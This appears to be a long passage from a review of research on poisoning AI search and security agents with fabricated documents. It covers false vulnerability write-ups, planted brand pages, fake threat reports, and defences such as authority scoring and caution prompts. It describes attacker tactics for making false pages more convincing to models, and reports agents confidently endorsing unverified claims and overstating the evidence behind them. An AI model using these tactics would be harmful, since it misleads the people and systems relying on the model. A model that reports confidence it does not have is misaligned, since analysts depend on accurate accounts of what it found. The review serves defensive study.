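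*RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) later used a similar two-step search on threat intelligence and got a smaller effect. It combined the search with checks on incoming documents and on the model's answers, and tested the whole system on 300 documents, 90 of which were poisoned with false claims and hidden instructions. The typical share of poisoned documents in the results fell from about 60% to 40%, so source scoring can evidently still leave a good deal of false text for the model to read.

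### An attacker who knows about the scoring

The attacker in these tests writes false text but doesn't try to earn authority. Jia and colleagues leave attacks on the scoring itself to future work, and mention an attacker who publishes accurate research for a long time before adding one false report. Such an author would have real citations and a good record, so the method would give the wrong result even while working as designed.

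An attacker may be able to do this more easily by publishing ten pages about a domain on ten different days. If the method treats each page as citing all the earlier ones, the formula gives the oldest page about 7.4 times the minimum. The most cited report in the four-document example gets only 2.6 times the minimum, although a famous report in a large collection would get far more. I would be cautious about the 7.4 figure, because the ten false passages per question in the threat-group tests got low scores. The effect may depend on pages that visibly build on one another.

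Inferred citations could even help a planted post when someone exposes it. Suppose the new report in the example is about the attacker's domain and contradicts the post. Under the instructions for inferring citations, a text builds on an earlier one if it responds to a limitation of that text, so the model might treat the rebuttal as a citation. The new report would then cite three documents, and the planted post's authority would rise to 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.0375/3 = 0.0481, while the new report's would stay at 0.0375. Checking whether one claim supports another should avoid this mistake, and Jia and colleagues suggest combining all three ways of finding links.

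### Established sources and first disclosures

There is a good case for judging a document by its source when an attacker can copy everything else. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gave models 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web documents for each. The models first rated the sources by web address alone, then answered from the highest-rated documents. Qwen3-14B answered 58% of the questions correctly with all ten documents and 77% with only the top-rated one. In a separate test, models that compared several websites usually rated them less accurately when they could also see text from the pages. A fake post in the style of a security company is designed to exploit this effect of page text.

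But the first report of a new threat has no citations either, and its author may be unknown. Yao and colleagues point out that PageRank can be slow to raise the rank of new authoritative sources and may rank a respected specialist blog too low. Author credibility should help a well-known laboratory with a new finding, but it can do little for a researcher who has never published or a company that reports an attack on its own network.

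Threat intelligence makes the problem worse because so little of it has a second source. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of suspicious IP addresses, using data from December 2017 to July 2018. In four of the six categories, including malware, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The figures were 73% for addresses that scan the internet and 88% for those that guess passwords. *Data Driven Threat Intelligence Metrics On Indicator Dissemination And Sharing* (Pinto, 2015) found that 96% to 97% of domain indicators were on only one list. These measurements are old and cover lists, which don't cite sources, but a rule requiring a second source would have rejected most of their entries.

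Paying for better sources may not solve this. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors' indicators for 22 attackers that both claimed to track, and found that only 2.5% to 4.0% overlapped on average. The shared indicators reached the second vendor about a month after the first. A genuine warning could therefore remain at the minimum score for weeks before another source confirms it, if one ever does, and the attack may be over by then. The largest source is not always the first to report, either. Li and colleagues found that some small feeds reported much of their shared data before the others.

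Fixed ratings by source type create the same conflict. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system for health questions that multiplies similarity by a preset weight: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.70 for an organization's report, 0.50 for a blog and 0.35 for an unknown source. With these weights, the fake post about the domain would score 0.84 × 0.50 = 0.42 as a blog. The legitimate document that replaced it would score 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.48 if it were an organization's report, and would rank above the fake post. But an honest blog post that was the first to call the domain malicious would also rank below that document if its similarity were 0.84.

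The most important number missing from the study is how often AuthRank suppresses honest new reports, which Jia and colleagues did not measure. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 other evaluations of defences and found that 12 also gave no false-positive rate for the defence as used. In Ceraku, the defended system gave fewer correct answers than the ordinary one even when the collection contained no poisoned documents, because it declined to answer more often. That system has several layers, though, so source scoring may not be the cause. A direct test would take past attacks, add the first honest report of each to a collection as it stood on the day the report was published, and count how often the report still reached the model.

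A security team could reduce the conflict by requiring an established source before a web page helps to close an alert, but letting an unknown author's warning trigger a closer look. Wrongly closing an alert can leave an intruder in the network, while checking a false warning usually takes up some of an analyst's time. Attackers could exploit this rule too, by publishing many false warnings about harmless domains, so it would work only if the team had time to check the warnings and didn't automatically block every domain named in them.

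## Experiments on security agents and analysts given false reports

The model that Jia and colleagues tested could compare the fake post only with other documents. A security agent often has its own evidence, such as source code or logs, and tools for getting more. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested how far that evidence protects an agent by giving AI agents false write-ups about software vulnerabilities and recording whether the agents based their plans on the false claims.

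The agents acted as attackers, trying to work out how to exploit the flaws, rather than investigating alerts. Like a security assistant, they read public security writing and had to decide whether to act on it.

### The targets and the false write-ups

Park and colleagues used 22 main targets. Eleven were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. They came from Dreamhack, a Korean site, and few people had written about them in English. The other 11 were real vulnerabilities from CVE, a public catalog, in products such as Jenkins, SharePoint and OpenSSL.

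The agent could search a private store of 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by meaning. Park and colleagues wrote false write-ups in the same style, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Each one looked like a solver's own notes and contained one central false claim, typically about something outside the code the agent had, such as how a library behaves at runtime. The false write-ups contained no instructions to the model, so they resemble planted web pages more than prompt injections.

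In one test, Park and colleagues gave the agent the false write-up along with the challenge files, so it did not have to search. In an end-to-end test, they put the false write-up into a copy of the store, and the agent had to find it and then attempt the challenge with its usual tools. They sometimes withheld the correct write-ups of the same challenge, leaving only the false one. They call this an "information monopoly", which is in effect a deliberately created data void.

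Their measure, the poison adoption rate, counts a case if the agent's strategy depends on a claim that appears only in the false write-up. It doesn't count a case if the agent repeats the claim and then ignores it. The measure covers both adoption and outweighing in the formula for a changed verdict, because the agent has already weighed the claim against any other evidence it had.

### What the agents did

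Under an information monopoly, the agents adopted every false claim that Park and colleagues list. Claude did so in five challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in the same five and four more. In four of the nine challenges, the agents dismissed a real vulnerability as unusable, which is the nearest equivalent to closing an alert about a real attack. In three, they tried a different attack route that didn't exist or didn't work. In the other two, they chose the right type of attack but got the method wrong.

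Some other false write-ups misled Claude Opus 4 but not the newer Opus 4.6, and others failed even when Park and colleagues gave them directly to the agent. The paper has no table of rates for all 11 challenges, so the perfect scores under a monopoly are not an average over the whole set.

In the test on real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about Log4Shell, Spring4Shell and a flaw in Jenkins, all well documented before its training ended, but adopted the false claims about seven vulnerabilities that became public later. Each of those seven claims concerned a technical detail that the official description of the flaw doesn't settle, often a safeguard that supposedly stood in the attacker's way. Opus 4.6 also rejected the false claim about a flaw in the database program Redis, even though that flaw became public after the training cutoff. It cited knowledge of how Redis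 isolates scripts, whereas an earlier model had adopted the claim. All 11 vulnerabilities were severe, so severity doesn't explain the difference.

The total is therefore seven adoptions out of 11, and every rate is either 0% or 100%. Park and colleagues don't say how many runs are behind each rate, so it is safer to read each one as a yes or no. A newer model may have learned about the seven vulnerabilities and may reject the same claims, but that knowledge wouldn't help it much with a domain that an attacker registers after the model is trained.

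In the end-to-end test, the attack rarely failed because the search missed the false write-up. The write-up ranked at or near the top in the successful cases, and when the attack failed, the agent had often read it and rejected it. These results are little guide to how often agents would find such a page on the open web, where it would compete with far more than the test's 8,651 documents, including the correct ones that the test removed.

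### The Verification Boundary

To explain why some claims failed, Park and colleagues sort claims into three levels by what the agent could use to refute them, and call the result the Verification Boundary. A claim is at Level 1 if the evidence that the agent can inspect, such as source code and configuration files, is enough to confirm or refute it. It is at Level 2 if that evidence is not enough but the model's knowledge from training allows a reliable judgment of whether the claim is plausible. Every other claim is at Level 3.

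| Level | What could refute the claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, code-verifiable | Files the agent can inspect | How SQLite keeps its log (end-to-end test) | The agent rejected it |
| 2, knowledge-verifiable | The model's training | A supposed safeguard in Redis | An earlier model adopted it, Opus 4.6 rejected it |
| 3, runtime-dependent | Neither | How glibc reads certain IP addresses | All three model families adopted it |

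The SQLite example comes from a challenge labeled dh-47. The false write-up made a claim about the write-ahead log, a file where the SQLite database records changes before applying them. The agent found the write-up in the store but relied on code in the challenge that contradicted the claim. In challenge dh-75, the false claim was about how glibc, a basic Linux library, interprets hexadecimal IP addresses. Nothing in the challenge's files showed whether the claim was true, and the agent adopted it.

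Checking the exact version of the library or running a small test could settle the glibc question, but none of the agents tried anything like this. Level 3 therefore includes both claims that are easy to check and claims that nobody outside the attacker's circle could check.

A better model can move claims from Level 3 to Level 2, as happened with Redis, but it can't supply missing evidence. Better tools could supply it if the model regularly used them. Access to the right logs may therefore matter more for a security assistant than the choice of model.

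One problem with the scheme is that the agent rejected the SQLite claim in the end-to-end test but adopted it when Park and colleagues supplied the write-up directly, even though the challenge's files came with it. Elsewhere in the paper, they list the same challenge as runtime-dependent. They don't explain why the results differed, but the agent may have read the code more closely when it had to work on the challenge with tools. If so, the level depends on what the agent looks at as well as on what is available.

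The scheme is also partly circular. For the real vulnerabilities, Park and colleagues used the adoption results to help assign the levels, so a claim that the agent adopted was more likely to be put at Level 3. The near-perfect fit between levels and results is therefore weaker support for the scheme than it seems. Its basic idea, that an agent can't refute a claim without evidence against it, is still plausible. A stricter test would have other people assign the levels before anyone ran the agents.

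### When caution and extra sources help

One of the two defences Park and colleagues tried was a verification prompt, an instruction to separate claims the agent can check against its own evidence from claims it can't. They tested it on five challenges in which the agents had adopted the false claim every time. With the prompt, adoption fell to 0% in four challenges and to roughly 0% in the fifth. The agents marked the claims as unverified and went back to a strategy based on the source code.

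In all five challenges, the agent had something to go back to. Park and colleagues do not report testing the prompt on the seven recent vulnerabilities, where the agent had much less to go back to. They expect the prompt would make an agent more cautious in such cases without showing it the right answer.

They also report no test of the prompt with honest write-ups. An agent that distrusted every claim about runtime behavior would get a perfect score against false write-ups but little use from true ones on the same subjects. As with AuthRank, the reported results don't show how much good information the defence throws away.

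The other defence was to retrieve several sources and compare them. Park and colleagues say this reduced adoption "substantially" when the store contained correct write-ups, but they give no figures. The defence fails under an information monopoly, because further searches return only more weak material or nothing. An attacker could also publish several false write-ups that agree with each other, which is the same problem as ten pages by one author. Park and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

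Verification prompts may suit alert triage better than exploitation. An agent trying to break into a program needs a plan, and labeling information "unverified" doesn't provide one. A triage assistant can return a verdict of "unknown" and pass the alert to an analyst, which is often the right response to an unfamiliar domain. This takes up the analyst's time, and could take up a lot of it if the assistant treated most of what it read on the web as unverified.

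In another respect, investigators are worse off because they get less feedback. An agent whose exploit fails has a hint that its information was wrong, but an assistant that closes an alert about a real attack may see no sign of its mistake for months.

### Where a benign domain and a false attribution would fall

The claim "this domain is benign" can fall at any of the three levels. If the organization's logs show internal files going to the domain, the claim is at Level 1, and the assistant can refute it. If the domain belongs to a famous company, the assistant can recognize it from training, so the claim is at Level 2. If the domain is new and the logs show a few short connections to it, the claim is at Level 3.

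The details supporting a claim can be easier to check than the claim itself. An assistant with a domain lookup can check the link to Akamai claimed in the fake post by "Eve Snoop", and one that can see which program opened the connection can check the post's claim about the browser extension. But even if both details are true, the owner might still use the domain for an attack later, and no lookup can show what the owner intends. An assistant can therefore refute "benign" much more easily than confirm it, so a verification prompt should treat a few confirmed details as weak support for the verdict.

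A claim that a particular group carried out an attack is at Level 2 when it contradicts something well known, such as Cozy Bear's link to Russia. A claim that a known group runs a new server is usually at Level 3. Even with a sample of the malware in its own records, the organization can't settle that claim without outside reports to compare the sample with.

Attribution can also fail without any planted page. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) points out that a genuine report on one group's attack often mentions other groups that have used the same methods, and that models easily confuse these groups with the one responsible. An attacker might therefore be able to implicate a rival without an outright lie, by publishing a report that discusses the rival at length alongside the new server, though nobody appears to have tested this.

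### Early work on false threat reports

The idea of publicly denying a real threat predates AI agents. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, described an attacker who posts that a real vulnerability does not exist, so that an automated system lowers its confidence in the correct report. They called this "negative" intelligence.

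As a defence, Khurana and colleagues built a reputation engine for Reddit posts. They collected 14,500 posts from Reddit's security forums and picked 2,000 at random. Five graduate students judged whether the posts were credible, with at least three students per post. After the researchers dropped the posts on which the students disagreed too much, 1,206 remained, 953 judged credible and 253 not.

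The engine combined the technical terms in a post with facts about the post and its author, such as votes, the age of the account and the reputation of linked websites. On a balanced set of about 500 posts, it was right 71.5% of the time and misclassified between a quarter and a third of the posts in each class. Its accuracy was 67% with the technical terms alone and 58% with only the facts about the post and author.

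Older posts, longer posts and posts with links to reputable sites tended to be credible. An attacker can give a fake post all three traits by publishing it before the attack, so that it predates the alert, and by making it long and adding reputable links. The students also had links to reputable sites to help them judge the posts, so the engine may have learned to predict the students' judgments rather than whether the posts were true.

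Two of the same researchers also helped test whether professionals could recognize machine-written fakes. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of each of 56 genuine texts and had it write a new continuation. One continuation described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as a Russian group based in Moscow.

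Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years of experience, each labeled 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes as true or fake. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74%) as true, so they labeled 47.5% of the texts correctly. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its own counts. The similar acceptance rates show that the professionals couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart, rather than that they found the fakes especially convincing.

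Ranade and colleagues did not let participants use search engines or other outside sources. An analyst with a browser could have refuted the claim about APT41 in a minute. The study therefore shows how little one can learn from the text alone, but it is weaker evidence of how professionals would perform in a real investigation.

The team also fed a false text to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. The text was about the SolarWinds hack, a large compromise carried out through that company's network software. An existing program extracted the text's claims and added them to the graph. When the team queried the graph for the methods used in the hack, it returned two genuine methods and two from the fake text, listed together without sources. This was a single demonstration and did not measure how often the attack succeeds. But an assistant that queried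 such a graph could adopt a planted claim without searching the web, and taking down the original page would not remove the claim from the graph.

In The Conversation, the researchers also describe a generated report about attacks on airlines' flight data, and warn that it could lead analysts to investigate invented software flaws while a real one went unfixed.

### Detectors and classifiers in 2025

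By 2025, researchers were generating fakes with newer models and could compare human readers with AI ones. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, generated synthetic threat reports, evaluated their quality and then tried to detect them. According to Jia and colleagues' summary of the results, people couldn't tell the generated reports from real ones, whatever their background, and detection needs a multi-step approach.

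Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, give more detail on a similar test. They picked the most realistic output of a small language model and mixed 50 generated samples with 50 written by people. Eleven cybersecurity students and ten professionals tried to tell them apart and averaged 49.95% accuracy, about the same as guessing. No professional scored above 57%. Of four general AI models given the same task, GPT-4o scored 52%, Llama 4 66%, Claude Sonnet 4 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%.

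Pietrzak and colleagues also trained their own detector. Its accuracy was 98.5% on texts similar to its training data and 84% on the survey samples, where it caught all 50 generated samples but also flagged 16 of the 50 genuine ones.

These tests are about who wrote a text, but a security team needs to know whether the text is true. A filter against machine-written text would block a correct report that a researcher drafted with a model, and it would let through a false report, since an attacker can write one by hand.

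Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, studied a different step, in which a classifier decides whether a text is about security at all. Threat intelligence systems use such classifiers to pick relevant posts out of a large stream. From 11,074 security-related tweets, Shafee and colleagues had GPT-4o write texts that looked like security messages but had no security content. For example, a text about a software upgrade might include an invented number in the style of a CVE entry. Three professionals removed 1,340 texts that didn't look enough like security messages, which left 9,734.

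A specialized classifier accepted 97% of the remaining texts as security-related. GPT-4o, which had written them, accepted 75%, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. The rates were similar for texts based on longer excerpts from threat reports (96%, 76% and 69%). Shafee and colleagues had refined their instructions to GPT-4o until the texts fooled the specialized classifier, which partly explains its 97% rate. Before the refinement, the classifier accepted 87% and the two general models accepted 51%.

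They then added 9,402 of the texts, with the wrong label, to the classifier's training data over seven rounds. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both how many of the relevant texts it finds and how many of the texts it picks are relevant, has a maximum of 1. It was 0.93 after the first 500 texts and 0.90 after 4,500, but fell to 0.57 by the end. The experiment assumes that analysts would confirm all these texts as genuine alerts. The professionals in the study had only judged whether the texts looked like security messages, and they knew the texts were fake, so an attacker would probably need many more texts to do the same damage.

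These percentages don't measure how often a system adopted a false claim about a domain, because the classifiers never had to decide whether a threat was real. The study does show that irrelevant text with the right vocabulary can get through a relevance filter like the one in Blue Helix.

### What fools people and what fools agents

People and agents seem to find some of the same features convincing. In the study by Pietrzak and colleagues, readers most often mistook generated samples for genuine ones when the samples had a personal voice or many technical terms and names. Park and colleagues noticed in their pilot tests that agents were more likely to believe first-person accounts with specific, made-up figures. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so the parallel is only suggestive. The professionals in 2021 recognized some of the GPT-2 fakes by their language errors, but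 current models make few such errors.

The larger difference is that the professionals in these studies had only the text and their own knowledge, while the agents had files and tools. The professionals did about as well as chance, and the agents rejected false claims when they found something that contradicted them. This doesn't show that agents are better than people at spotting false reports, because the people had no way to check the claims. Nobody seems to have given human analysts the same write-ups, code and tools as Park and colleagues' agents. An experienced analyst might well have thought to test the glibc claim, which none of the agents did.

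Being good at spotting machine-written text does not seem to protect a model from false claims either. Claude Sonnet 4 recognized most of the generated samples in one study, while other Claude models adopted false claims in the other. The comparison is loose because the models and texts were different, but the two tasks have little in common anyway. A model can recognize a style from the page alone, but it needs evidence from elsewhere to find out that a well-written statement about a library or a domain is false.

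This matters for any system where a person approves an agent's findings. A reviewer of a Blue Helix submission who reads only the agent's summary and the web page behind it is in much the same position as the professionals in 2021. To add real protection, the reviewer would have to check evidence the page's author doesn't control, such as the organization's own traffic to the domain.

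## Experiments on general search agents given fabricated pages

The agents that Park and colleagues tested could check some false claims against source code. A general search agent, which answers a question by searching and reading in several rounds, can usually check a claim only against other pages it finds and what its model learned in training. Researchers have tested such agents with fabricated pages mostly on trivia and shopping. The main experiments used stored pages instead of the live web, so the researchers knew which pages were false and could track what an agent did after finding one.

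### One false page among 100,000

*Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the software company Salesforce, tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, on trivia questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. A typical question lists several conditions, and the agent must search repeatedly to find the one person or thing that meets them all. One asks for a fictional character who talks to the audience, got help from ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes; the answer is Plastic Man. The agents searched BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection of documents that stands in for the web.

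To get a plausible wrong answer for each question, Salesforce collected mistakes that four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had made on the same benchmark. It kept 641 questions after filtering. For each question, it had gpt-oss-120B write a page that met every condition and named the wrong answer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer matched the wrong one exactly, so the success rates may be slightly too low.

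In one test, Salesforce inserted the false page into the results of one of the agent's first five searches. The agent then gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The choice of search made little difference, although the larger model answered a few more questions correctly when the page appeared in the fourth or fifth.

In another test, the agents had to find the false pages among more than 100,000 clean documents, with one false page for each question. The larger model gave the attacker's answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If it accepted the false page's answer as often as in the forced test, it would have found the page for about 29% of the questions (0.229/0.8), and so would have avoided the attacker's answer more often by missing the page than by rejecting it. An agent working on a BrowseComp question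 searches for one condition at a time and can easily miss a page written for the whole question. A page about a single domain is easier to find by searching for the domain's name.

Salesforce also tested an attack in which the attacker doesn't know the exact question. It split each question into three facts and planted a page about each. The larger model still gave the attacker's answer 18.5% of the time, though the attack required three times as many pages.

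The larger model lost 12.9 points of accuracy but gave the attacker's answer to 22.9% of the questions, so about 10 points of that 22.9% probably came from questions it would have got wrong anyway. On those questions, the attacker's answer replaced a wrong answer or no answer, which is closer to the situation of an assistant that knows nothing about a new domain.

Both models searched less and reported higher confidence after they found a false page. Salesforce attributes this to the agent switching from looking for an answer to trying to confirm the one it has. The agent often found no support but still gave the answer confidently. An analyst would therefore learn little from the confidence figure in a verdict such as "benign, 95% confident".

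Misplaced confidence may be a more general effect of fabricated pages than reduced searching. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), the accuracy of every frontier model tested collapsed when one false page appeared at the top of the results. The models' stated confidence stayed high, and they used their tools about as often as before. Some failed after very few calls and others after very many. The agents in *DRNOISE* (2026) searched less deeply when a page stated the false answer directly, but in two of the cases examined, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving evidence that refuted it. Requiring assistants to run a minimum number of searches would prevent only some of these errors.

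### The same false claim in three forms

In September 2026, half a year after several Chinese chatbots recommended a fitness tracker that didn't exist, Bi and colleagues published a benchmark that varies how convincing the false pages look. It is called HAE-GEO, after generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI search services retrieve and cite it. The benchmark has 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands of products such as sunscreen, power banks and liver supplements. Each brand has five false pages at each of three levels, or 770 pages per level. The brand, the claim and the number of pages stay the same, and only the presentation changes:

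- Level 1 is a bare assertion, typically a personal or community post that praises the brand with little evidence.
- Level 2 is camouflage. The same praise appears inside a buying guide, ranking or review that also contains some true information.
- Level 3 is apparent corroboration. Ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback seem to support the claim, and they appear on pages of different types.

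The corroboration counts as no more than one source, for the same reason that ten pages by one author do. Ten agents answered 120 questions in Chinese. Half were requests for a comparison or recommendation, and half were about whether something was reliable. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent had to open a page to read it. Each agent had ten rounds before it had to answer.

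Bi and colleagues check each run for five states. Exposure means a false page naming the brand appeared in the agent's search results or the agent opened one. Adoption means the agent treated the brand as a candidate, or accepted a claim about it, in a visible message before the final answer. Verification means the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that wasn't part of the attack. Endorsement means the agent described the brand favorably in its final answer, even if only as "worth considering". Recovery, as before, is adoption followed by verification and no endorsement. An agent can skip states, for example by endorsing a brand it hadn't mentioned earlier.

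The main measure, the fooled rate, is the percentage of exposed runs that end in endorsement. The table gives this rate for six of the ten agents. Each cell lists the rate with the standard instructions, then the rate with a caution prompt that warned the agent about fake reviews and unfamiliar brands.

| Agent | Bare assertion (%) | Camouflage (%) | Apparent corroboration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
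| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 → 17.2 | 38.6 → 19.6 | 51.6 → 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3 → 33.3 | 47.6 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 42.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5 → 10.9 | 32.3 → 24.2 | 35.9 → 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 30.6 | 43.8 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 42.6 | 69.4 → 60.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 → 54.7 | 63.8 → 51.7 | 65.1 → 46.8 |
| Average of all ten | 43.4 → 28.6 | 48.0 → 36.2 | 51.0 → 38.8 |

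Only 64 of the 120 questions carry a fake-brand label, and the percentages are consistent with about 60 exposed runs per cell. With that few runs, chance can move a rate by about 12 points in either direction, so most of the small differences between neighboring cells are not meaningful. The averages are more reliable, and they rise from the bare assertion to apparent corroboration, with and without the caution prompt.

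The agents' understanding of the evidence worsened much more than their answers did. A GPT-5.5 judge scored from 0 to 2 how well each agent recognized what was wrong with the false pages. With the standard instructions, the average fell from 1.02 for the bare assertion to 0.33 for apparent corroboration, while the fooled rate rose by only about 8 points. Many agents evidently left out the fake brand without noticing that the evidence for it was fake, perhaps because they had found a real brand they preferred. A security assistant is less likely to avoid the error by luck in this way, because it has to judge the one domain in the alert.

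Bi and colleagues tested Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B with several rounds of searching and with a single search followed by a forced answer. Both models endorsed fewer fake brands when they could keep searching, but they hardly got better at recognizing false evidence.

### Distinct sources and repeated ones

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the number of false sources in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer IT, and replaced some of the real search results with pages recommending an invented product or service. With one false source, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented product or service 39% of the time. The rate rose to 55% with two sources of different types and 77% with three. It stayed about the same when the additional results were copies of one institutional-looking source.

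The model gave no extra weight to copies, but it did to differently named sources that all came from the same researchers. Filtering out duplicate text would not catch these sources, because each page was worded differently.

A chain of citations, in which a review cited an official-looking page and a forum post cited both, worked even better on most models. On average it succeeded in 37.2% of cases, compared with 24.8% for three sources that didn't mention each other and 14.2% for a single official-looking source. The chain ought to be weaker because its sources openly depend on one another, but genuine security news often follows the same pattern, with a laboratory's report, an article about the report and a forum thread about the article.

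Chen and colleagues also compared commands with false statements hidden in the same places in a page's code. On Gemini 3 Flash, the commands worked in 2.3% of cases and the false statements in 18.2%. The difference was much smaller on the other models, most of which ignored both. The difference fits the finding by Caville and colleagues that declarative claims work better than injected commands.

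A single altered page can lead a model to recommend a fake brand if that page is the first search result. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, took ten real search results for each of 225 products and changed the leading brand's name to an invented one in some of them. Twelve models then made recommendations from these pages without searching again. With only the first page altered, the two most vulnerable models recommended the fake brand in 27% of cases. One altered page further down the list had almost no effect, with rates of 1% to 4%. With the top three pages altered, the rates ranged from 13.3% to 73.8%, depending on the model.

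The models that accepted the fabricated pages also overstated the evidence in them. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a fake brand of screen protector, citing praise from technical communities when the pages contained none. An analyst who reads only the assistant's summary of a planted post could therefore see more support for the post's claims than the attacker wrote.

The two June 2026 studies have conflicting results on which models are safe. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of the 12 models that Luo and Chen tested, with attacks succeeding in 13.3% of cases, but the least resistant of the 13 that Chen and colleagues tested, at 31.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a fake product in 49.8% of cases in Luo and Chen's study and in none of the 264 attack cases in the other. The studies differ in language, subject, how the researchers made the false pages, and whether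 the model could search again, and any of these differences might explain the reversal. A security team can't choose a safe model from either ranking and would have to test the model in its own setup.

### Caution prompts and their cost

The caution prompt in HAE-GEO told agents to check unfamiliar brands against official and independent sources, to treat rankings and single reviews as weak evidence, and to say when the evidence was insufficient. It lowered the average fooled rate by 12 to 15 points, but the benefit varied a lot between models. Kimi-K3's fooled rate on bare assertions fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6-sol's stayed at 33.3%.

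Chen and colleagues got a similar result with a prompt that required two or three independent sources for each claim. Attack success fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Many attacks may still have worked because the agents couldn't reliably tell whether sources were independent.

In Luo and Chen's test, a caution prompt raised the average fooled rate by 10.5 points. The prompt told models to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources. The rate rose by an average of 24 points for the six closed models, and by 44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think the prompt made models examine a fake brand that they would otherwise have passed over in favor of brands they knew. The instruction about agreement may also have raised the rate, because the three altered pages supported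 each other and the model had no way to look further.

The effect of reasoning also differed between the two studies. Switching it on raised the fooled rate by 18 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 9 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash in Luo and Chen's test, but lowered it by 9 to 20 points for both models that Bi and colleagues tried. Bi and colleagues' agents could run another search when they doubted a result. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies also used different models. It does suggest that a caution prompt is a poor idea for an assistant that answers from one fixed set of search results.

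Prompting agents to be cautious has drawbacks even where it works. In HAE-GEO, the prompt added 1.8 tool calls per question and increased the amount of text processed by about a quarter, ranging from 8.6% for GLM-5.2 to 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. Answers to questions with false pages became less useful for all ten agents, by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. On clean pages, which few tests of defences in the field include, the usefulness score barely changed, rising for four agents and falling for five.

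Stricter filters removed the fake brand much more often, but they also removed most of the legitimate recommendations. Luo and Chen tried one that accepted a brand only if four of the ten pages mentioned it, which removed the fake brand in 90% of cases and 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Another accepted only brands that the model could name without searching, and it removed 95% of the fakes and 68% of the legitimate recommendations. A security version of the second filter would reject every report about a domain that appeared after the model's training, including correct ones.

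### Why checking seldom led to recovery

Bi and colleagues' agents checked a fake brand in about 2% of exposed runs with the standard instructions and about 17% with the caution prompt. The rate with the caution prompt was the same at all three levels, but the agents still endorsed more brands at level 3 than at level 1, so a lack of checking can't explain the difference.

Few of these checks led to a recovery. Seventeen percent amounts to roughly 300 runs, but the check came after the agent had visibly adopted the brand in only 23 of them (11 at level 1, nine at level 2 and three at level 3). The agent then dropped the brand in 17 of the 23. With the standard instructions, there were only two such runs at each level. Bi and colleagues report recovery rates with the prompt of 81.8% (nine of 11) at level 1, 66.7% (six of nine) at level 2 and 66.7% (two of three) at level 3. These samples are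 far too small to show that recovery gets harder as the false evidence gets better.

With the prompt, agents visibly adopted a fake brand in about 330 runs and then tried to verify it in only 7% of them. When they did, they usually dropped it. The problem therefore seems to be that agents rarely went back to check a claim they had accepted, rather than that "verification rarely becomes recovery."

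The strict definition of verification also makes recovery look rarer than it was. An agent that searches for an invented brand, finds no independent page about it and drops it for that reason has acted sensibly, but the run doesn't count as verified because the agent opened no new page. GPT-5.6-sol could never count as recovering, since its records contain no text between the tool calls and the final answer. Other errors make recovery look more common. In one Claude Sonnet 4.6 example, the software recorded a recovery for an invented power bank, but the agent had probably never adopted the brand. It had only described, critically, how a web page kept recommending it.

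Checking the finished answer may catch some of what the agent missed. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested prompts that encourage verification, and a separate agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report. Both reduced the number of false conclusions, alone and together, but did not eliminate them. The checker should preferably be a different model. When Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers to consumer IT questions, the models gave answers that recommended a fake product an average of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model gave them 0.30.

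### How far the results carry over to security work

The fooled rate covers the last two factors in the formula for a changed verdict, adoption and outweighing. In the invented example, these were 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 15%. If the average rates of 43% to 51% in HAE-GEO held for security assistants, about three times as many verdicts would change. They probably don't hold exactly, and there are reasons to expect both lower and higher rates.

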